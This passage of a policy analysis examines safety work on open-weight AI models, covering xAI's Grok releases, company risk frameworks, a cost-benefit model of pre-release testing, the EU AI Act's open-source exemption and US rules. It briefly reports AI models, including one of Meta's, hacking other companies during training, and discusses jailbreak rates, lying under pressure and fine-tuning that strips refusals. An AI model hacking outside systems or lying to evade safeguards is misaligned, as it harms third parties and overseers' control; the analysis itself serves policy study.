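Few people seem to use the model, which limits the harm. Its page showed 7,813 downloads in a month and no hosting firm offering it. Limited safety work may be proportionate for an obsolete model that needs expensive hardware, but the same approach would be much more dangerous with Grok 4. Human experts average 22.1% on the virology test, about a third of Grok 4's score. xAI called this the area of highest concern and added filters for biological and chemical weapons. It also found that putting its refusal policy in the system prompt "greatly reduces"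 harmful answers. A downloaded copy of the weights would not include the filters. Its owner could add the system prompt, since xAI publishes the ones for its consumer products, but could just as easily leave it out.

The closed models' documents were also late. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, although it claimed to have tested the model internally (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). A year later, the company launched Grok 4.5 without a model card (Park, 2026, *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the company pitched the model for coding and agent work.

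SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) has about eight pages on safety and fourteen on abilities such as coding and engineering. SpaceXAI writes that the card's "primary purpose" is to detail the model's capabilities. The safety pages still contain far more than Grok 2's card, including results for the model with its safeguards removed.

SpaceXAI calls Grok 4.5's knowledge of dangerous biology "sub-threshold" but doesn't give the threshold, so the claim is hard to assess. Grok 4.5 scored almost 16 points higher on the virology test than Muse Spark, which Meta had judged likely "high risk" without safeguards. However, the companies may have run the test differently, and Meta based its judgement on more than one score.

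For its next model, SpaceXAI gave outside evaluators a version without restrictions, and they confirmed the company's findings on hacking, according to the *Grok 4.6 Model Card*. The success rate of standard jailbreaks fell from 0.73% to 0.04%, but the rate on another set, StrongREJECT, rose from 1.5% to 3.9%.

### Whether xAI's rules cover open weights

xAI's risk framework of August 2025 was in force when the company published Grok 2. xAI (2025) wrote that the framework covered the "release" of its models, but it didn't mention open weights. The framework set two numerical limits. A system had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry, and lie in fewer than half the cases on MASK, the test of honesty under pressure. Grok 4 lied in 43%. In the discussion under *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one participant objected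 that lying under pressure has almost nothing to do with the risk of losing control of an AI system.

The first limit is more relevant to open models, but it applies to a deployed system with filters, and a downloaded model lacks those filters. The emergency measures xAI planned, revoking users' accounts or shutting the model down, would not affect downloaded copies either.

xAI's current framework took effect on 30 June 2026. It drops both numerical limits and refers to risk tiers and thresholds without giving figures for them (xAI, 2026). It still doesn't mention open weights, though two phrases could apply to them. xAI promises safeguards that take account of a model's "release and distribution strategy", and it accepts incident reports from "downstream modifiers". The European code, whose safety chapter xAI has signed, uses similar wording about release strategy and gives fine-tuning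 as an example of an attack. xAI's framework discusses jailbreaks at length but not fine-tuning. It covers only frontier models, so it may no longer apply to an old flagship by the time xAI publishes it.

The Grok 2 licence, which xAI (2025) last updated in November, makes users responsible for "appropriate safety measures, including filters and human oversight". Users must also follow xAI's acceptable use policy. One version of that policy bans weapons development and prohibits circumventing safeguards without xAI's "official blessing". Read literally, this would stop outside researchers from testing how easily retraining removes Grok 2's refusals, which xAI hasn't reported itself.

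The Grok 2 licence bans using the model or its outputs to train other general-purpose models, but a later clause states that the agreement places no restrictions on the use of outputs. xAI would have trouble enforcing the ban against a competitor who cited that clause.

### Comparing the three companies

| | Alibaba | Mistral | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models it has kept closed | The largest, such as Qwen3-Max | Some commercial models, such as Medium 3 | Current Grok models |
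| Filter for people who deploy the open models | Qwen3Guard, free to download | A hosted moderation service | Grok 2's users have to find their own |
| Licence on recent open models | Apache 2.0 for Qwen3 | Apache 2.0 or modified MIT | xAI's own, with a use policy |

Alibaba has done the most of the three for people who deploy open models responsibly, because a small business can run Qwen3Guard on its own computers at almost no cost. xAI has the strictest licence and provides the least safety information about its open model, whereas Meta gave Muse Spark Open both tight terms and extra safety training. xAI's approach fits the idea that a company can use legal terms in place of technical work, but one model is weak evidence for that.

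Grok 2 also shows how comparing a company's open and closed models can mislead. The LessWrong post describes the Grok 4 card as xAI's first, so Grok 2 had no model card while customers were paying for it in 2024. When xAI released the weights, it published a card without safety results. xAI treated the open and hosted versions almost equally because it published next to nothing about the safety of either.

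If one company spends 2 units on the safety of its open model and 2 on its closed one, the gap is zero. If another spends 30 and 100, the gap of 70 makes its open model look neglected, even though it spends fifteen times as much on that model's safety as the first company spends on its open model.

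## Whether irreversible release or revenue attracts more safety spending

A company can't fully withdraw a model after releasing it openly, so it has reason to look harder for flaws beforehand. But it also has reason to favour its flagship in safety spending, because a mistake there can reduce revenue, bring lawsuits and damage the company's reputation.

### One test on two models

Suppose a company can run a pre-release test with a 30% chance of finding a flaw that would cause one unit of harm a month. If the model is hosted, the company would otherwise notice the flaw in use and fix it after a month, so the test prevents an average of 0.3 units of harm. If the model is open, the flaw would persist in downloaded copies for 24 months, so the test prevents an average of 0.3 × 24 = 7.2 units. In both cases, the test prevents harm only if the company acts on the finding before release.

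The test therefore does 24 times as much good on the open model. But suppose the company bears 50% of the harm from the hosted model, through lost customers, lawsuits and bad publicity, and only 2% of the harm from the open one. Testing the hosted model then saves the company 0.15 units, and testing the open one saves it 0.144. A company that cared only about its own losses would slightly prefer to test the hosted model first.

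The company's gain is p × h × T × s, where p is the chance of finding the flaw, h the monthly harm, T the number of months the flaw would last and s the share of the harm the company bears. Each row below changes one assumption.

| Assumption changed | Harm prevented, hosted | Harm prevented, open | Company's gain, hosted | Company's gain, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 7.2 | 0.15 | 0.144 |
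| The company bears 5% of open harm | 0.3 | 7.2 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| The company bears 20% of hosted harm | 0.3 | 7.2 | 0.06 | 0.144 |
| A hosted flaw takes three months to fix | 0.9 | 7.2 | 0.45 | 0.144 |
| Harm from the open model falls by 10% a month as people leave it | 0.3 | 2.8 | 0.15 | 0.055 |
| The hosted flaw does ten times as much harm a month | 3.0 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 0.144 |

The company would test the open model first if it bore just 2.1% of the harm from that model instead of 2%. Changing p doesn't affect the order, because it changes both gains equally. In every row, though, the test prevents more harm on the open model.

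The last row is probably the most realistic for a company like OpenAI, whose hosted models have far more users than gpt-oss. In that row, the company has about ten times as much reason to test the hosted model as the open one, even though testing the open one would prevent more than twice as much harm.

The cost of the test matters too. If it costs 0.2 units, a company with the original numbers wouldn't test either model, even though testing the open one would prevent harm worth 36 times the cost. A company can therefore treat the two models equally and still seriously underinvest in the open one.

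Nobody has measured the share of harm that a company bears, and 2% may be too low for a well-known developer. Developers disclaim liability in their licences, and another firm often hosts the model that causes the harm, but newspapers still name the developer. Meta had to answer for ChatBIT, which it had no part in building. A scandal over an open model could also drive away customers of the company's hosted models, in which case revenue would be a reason to test the open model.

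### When the company spends the money

Revenue can also make a company do less testing before a launch. Delaying a flagship model by a month costs the company a month of sales, and it can fix many flaws later. In *Sell First, Fix Later* (2006), the economists Ashish Arora, Jonathan Caulkins and Rahul Telang modelled this choice for ordinary software. A patch costs about the same to write for a thousand users as for a million, so a vendor with a larger market has more reason to release early with more bugs and spend more on repairs.

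If AI companies behave the same way, the flagship should get more safety spending in total, much of it after launch, while the open model should get a larger share of its safety spending before release. But the model of software sales assumes that the vendor loses money when customers run into bugs, and many victims of AI misuse, such as the target of a cyberattack, are not customers.

Developers of open models also leave safety work to the firms that adapt them. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), by Benjamin Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari, models a general developer, a specialist who adapts its model, and a regulator. The paper finds that a weak safety standard for the specialist alone can make the final product less safe, because the general developer can leave more of the work to the specialist. The two firms in the paper share revenue, however, while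 the developer of an open model often earns nothing from the firms that adapt it, so its incentive to help them could be even weaker.

Neither model covers a company that divides its safety budget between open and closed product lines. The simple example above does, but only roughly, because it treats all safety work as alike.

### Which safety work is worth more before an open release

If a test finds dangerous knowledge in a model's weights, the company may have to withhold the model, because refusal training won't remove that knowledge. The test then helps only if the company would stop the release after a bad result.

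Suppose releasing the weights is worth 2 units to the company, in publicity and adoption. If the model has the flaw, it will do 24 units of harm over two years, of which the company bears 2%, or 0.48. The company therefore still gains 1.52 units by releasing a model it knows to be dangerous. It would release the model whatever the test found, so the test is worth nothing to the company if it considers only its own interests.

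If the release were worth only 0.3 units, the company would withhold a flawed model and save 0.18 units. With a 30% chance of finding the flaw, the test would be worth 0.054 units to the company. So a company has the least self-interest in testing the open releases it wants most. Safety frameworks can correct this if they commit a company in advance to withholding a model that fails, and if outsiders can check that the company kept that commitment.

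A company that ignores most of the harm from an open release will probably ignore most of the benefit too. Open weights benefit researchers, small firms and people who want privacy, without those users paying the developer. If their gains came to 30 units in the example, releasing even the flawed model would do more good than harm. A company that weighs mainly its own gains and losses could therefore withhold too much or too little, depending on the model.

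Irreversibility also makes waiting more valuable. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when a decision can't be undone and better information is coming, keeping the choice open has a value of its own. They were writing about developing natural land, but the point also applies to model weights. A company can't recall weights it has released, so keeping a model closed for now preserves the option to release it later.

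Safeguards that users can remove are less valuable in an open release. If refusal training prevents 80% of the harm from the original model, but half of all harm comes from altered copies, the training prevents only 40% of the total. A company that responds sensibly to the fact that an open release can't be undone should therefore spend relatively more on adversarial fine-tuning, data filtering and deciding whether to release. OpenAI's spending on the gpt-oss study fits this prediction well.

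### The European Union's exemption for open-source models

Law can make a company address harm it would otherwise ignore. The EU's AI Act does this for developers of the most capable open models and requires much less of developers of other open models.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the basic duties for developers of general-purpose models. They must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties and from appointing a representative, but they must still adopt a copyright policy and publish the summary.

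In its guidelines on the Act, the European Commission (2025) gives two reasons for the exemption. Open models can support research and economic growth, and a developer that publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model has already provided much of the transparency the law is meant to ensure. The second reason explains why the exemption covers only paperwork and stops at models with "systemic risk". Publishing a dangerous model's weights lets people inspect it but doesn't make it less dangerous. The European Commission's *Recital 104*, part of the Act's official explanatory text, likewise says that an open licence isn't enough to exempt such a model.

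For smaller models, the exemption probably has little direct effect on safety testing, because the Act's duty to test for systemic risk doesn't apply to them, open or closed. But a company that publishes a small model under an open-source licence doesn't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators, including the results of the model's evaluations, while a company that sells access to an equally capable closed model does.

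The exemption also depends on the licence. The Commission's guidelines rule out licences that require extra permission above a certain number of users, or payment for use above a certain scale. Llama 4's licence fails this condition. Muse Spark Open's probably does too, because large hosting firms need a separate agreement with Meta, so the release fits the exemption less well than Kitson suggested. Apache 2.0 and MIT, the licences of Gemma 4, gpt-oss, Phi and Muse Glimmer, pass easily. The guidelines allow proportionate restrictions on especially dangerous uses if they don't unfairly single out particular users.

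### Which open models cross the European threshold

The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities associated with systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation as posing systemic risk.

gpt-oss-120b is probably below the line. OpenAI trained it for 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, each of which can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at ordinary 16-bit precision. Even at full speed, which chips never sustain in practice, that comes to about 7.6 × 10²⁴.

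Training Muse Spark Open could well have taken more than 10²⁵ operations. A common estimate of training computation is six operations per active parameter for each token of text. With 42 billion active parameters, the model would reach 10²⁵ operations after about 40 trillion tokens. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, so 40 trillion is plausible for a large developer.

A company with a systemic-risk model has to test it (including against attacks), assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. Safeguards don't remove a model from this category. Under the Commission's guidelines, such a model "still poses systemic risks which must continuously be assessed and mitigated". Under Meta's framework, by contrast, safeguards can lower a model's risk rating.

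The guidelines also say that someone who modifies a model normally becomes its legal provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. The Commission chose this threshold partly because it thinks the original developer can't reasonably foresee how larger changes will affect systemic risk. This implies that the developer should be able to foresee the effects of smaller changes, which is a good legal argument for adversarial fine-tuning before release.

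The Commission can now enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $200 billion in annual turnover, roughly Meta's size in 2025, the maximum is $6 billion. A 1% chance of that fine is an expected loss of $60 million, far more than it would cost to remove a model's refusals and test the result. The Commission can also order a company to recall a model from the market, but this won't remove copies on people's own computers.

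In July 2026, the EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) to simplify the Act's implementation. In September, Constantin still described the open-source exemption as excluding models with systemic risk. The Commission's first enforcement decisions will show how much this limit matters.

### American state laws and the federal exclusion

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and, by the day they deploy a new model, a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risk. The law defines deployment to include making a model available for others to copy or modify, so publishing weights counts as deployment.

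New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, requires large developers to produce similar safety documents and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Neither state exempts open models or sets stricter requirements for them. A developer mostly has to follow and explain its own rules, so a company whose rules don't cover retraining could comply without running a fine-tuning test.

The 10²⁶ threshold may exclude every open model from the four companies. gpt-oss is far below it, and the much smaller Gemma 4, Phi and Muse Glimmer almost certainly are too. By the earlier estimate, Muse Spark Open would need about 400 trillion tokens to reach it, although heavy reinforcement learning could supply part of the compute. California's maximum penalty, $1 million per violation, is also a minor expense for companies of this size.

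The federal government went further and excluded open models from its testing. On 4 August 2026, Reuters' *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* (2026) cited two sources who said the administration had told leading AI companies of the decision that day. Other outlets confirmed this through their own sources. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy, which focuses on cybersecurity risks.

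The policy is a voluntary framework that followed an executive order in June. Axios reported that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either. During a 30-day review before release, the company keeps the model in a high-security environment, limits its own employees' access and logs who uses it. By its own terms, the framework does not restrict open models after release.

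The White House had not published the text by 13 October, when Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions* noted continuing doubts about which models it covers. In September, more than 25 organisations had asked for its release. According to The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (2026), they argued that the secrecy favours the biggest companies, because officials had shown the text mainly to those companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers.

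The exclusion conflicts with the irreversibility argument. If a government test has the same 30% chance of finding a flaw, it prevents 0.3 units of harm on the hosted model and 7.2 on the open one. Officials can download and test an open model without permission, but only after it is too late to stop the release.

There is also a reasonable case for the exclusion. If a closed model would do more than 24 times as much harm each month as an open one, testing it first is the better use of limited staff. That is quite possible in hacking, where OpenAI's hosted models had moved far ahead of gpt-oss. A voluntary review also has limited reach. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a source who said that companies take part to stay in the government's "good graces", and that "China doesn't care about that". Reviewing only American open models could slow them without affecting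 Qwen or Kimi.

The exclusion may also be temporary. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), relaying American reports, said that open-weight models might have to undergo review later if their abilities improve sharply. But the first model to improve that much could already be public before officials realise what it can do.

### Why companies open their models

Companies that give away weights usually expect to gain in some other way. Alibaba hopes to sell cloud computing. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so giving models away costs it less than it would cost a company that depends on subscriptions. Time observed that Meta's earlier open releases had put its competitors under financial pressure. OpenAI's case looks more like a response to competition. In January 2025, soon after DeepSeek published R1, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open source.

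Meta's incentives have changed. In an open letter in July 2024, Zuckerberg pointed out that Meta's business wasn't selling access to models, so releasing them didn't undercut its revenue. Meta now charges for access to Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder, and publishing their weights would give customers a free alternative. Fortune (2025) noted that Zuckerberg had left open the possibility of no longer releasing models openly if their capabilities changed significantly.

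Zuckerberg's August 2026 essay makes a political case for openness. He argues that no single AI system can serve everybody's conflicting interests, so safety depends on many people having powerful systems that check one another. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he says, that person could win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are today. Similarly, he argues that a lone owner of superhuman hacking skills could break into almost anything, while wide access would let everyone secure their own systems.

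The hacking argument has some merit, because defenders can use the same model to find flaws before attackers do. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) quotes Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future making a similar point about protecting voting and benefits systems. But the argument holds only if defenders fix their systems quickly. An attacker needs only one unpatched machine, and a hospital with old equipment may take months to install a patch.

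Biology fits the argument less well, since people can't update their immune systems as they update software. The essay recommends controlling physical materials and speeding up the approval of new treatments. Both are good ideas, but they would help whether or not Meta published another model. The essay also notes that bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so. It says Meta should "adjust our strategy" if harmful examples begin to emerge. Meta could do that with a hosted model, but it couldn't recall the weights of an open one after evidence of harm appeared.

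The essay's plans could also make Meta's hosted models more like open ones. The essay promises a fully private mode for personal agents, in which even Meta can't see users' information. If that mode prevents Meta from monitoring misuse, flaws in a hosted model could take longer to discover. In the table above, increasing the delay from one month to three tripled the value of testing the hosted model before launch.

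### The critics' replies

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety non-profit, doubted that Meta or anyone else could control a system far more capable than today's. Chan and Ortutay report that he pointed to recent incidents in which AI models, including one of Meta's, had hacked other companies. He wants governments to help pause advanced AI development.

This objection applies more to building such systems than to publishing them. According to Xinhua, OpenAI and Anthropic said their incidents happened during training, so keeping the weights closed had not prevented them. Open release would still make the problem harder, because a developer can shut down a runaway copy only if it runs that copy itself.

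Lane agreed that open-source AI is important but argued that if everyone used systems designed by Meta, only Meta would gain, even if those systems were fully open. PPC Land, a marketing news site, counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in the essay and none of "advertising". A self-interested argument can still be right, but it is not a reliable way to predict what Meta will do when openness and revenue conflict.

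The essay also says that even a two-month lead over rivals is "incredibly valuable", and that delaying American releases by a month could help foreign developers get ahead. It accepts longer delays for safety when American companies are further ahead. On this view, the time available for testing depends on the competition as well as on the model's danger. A company that believes it is barely ahead would have the least time to find flaws that it can't fix after release.

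The proposal most likely to change Meta's incentives is for its board of directors to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) also reported this plan. If directors can stop a release that Meta's executives want, a bad test result could prevent publication even when it would be profitable. But the essay acknowledges that Meta is founder-controlled, and Zuckerberg holds a majority of the shareholder votes, so he can decide who sits on the board. Meta isn't known to have published the board's criteria or its review of Muse Spark Open.
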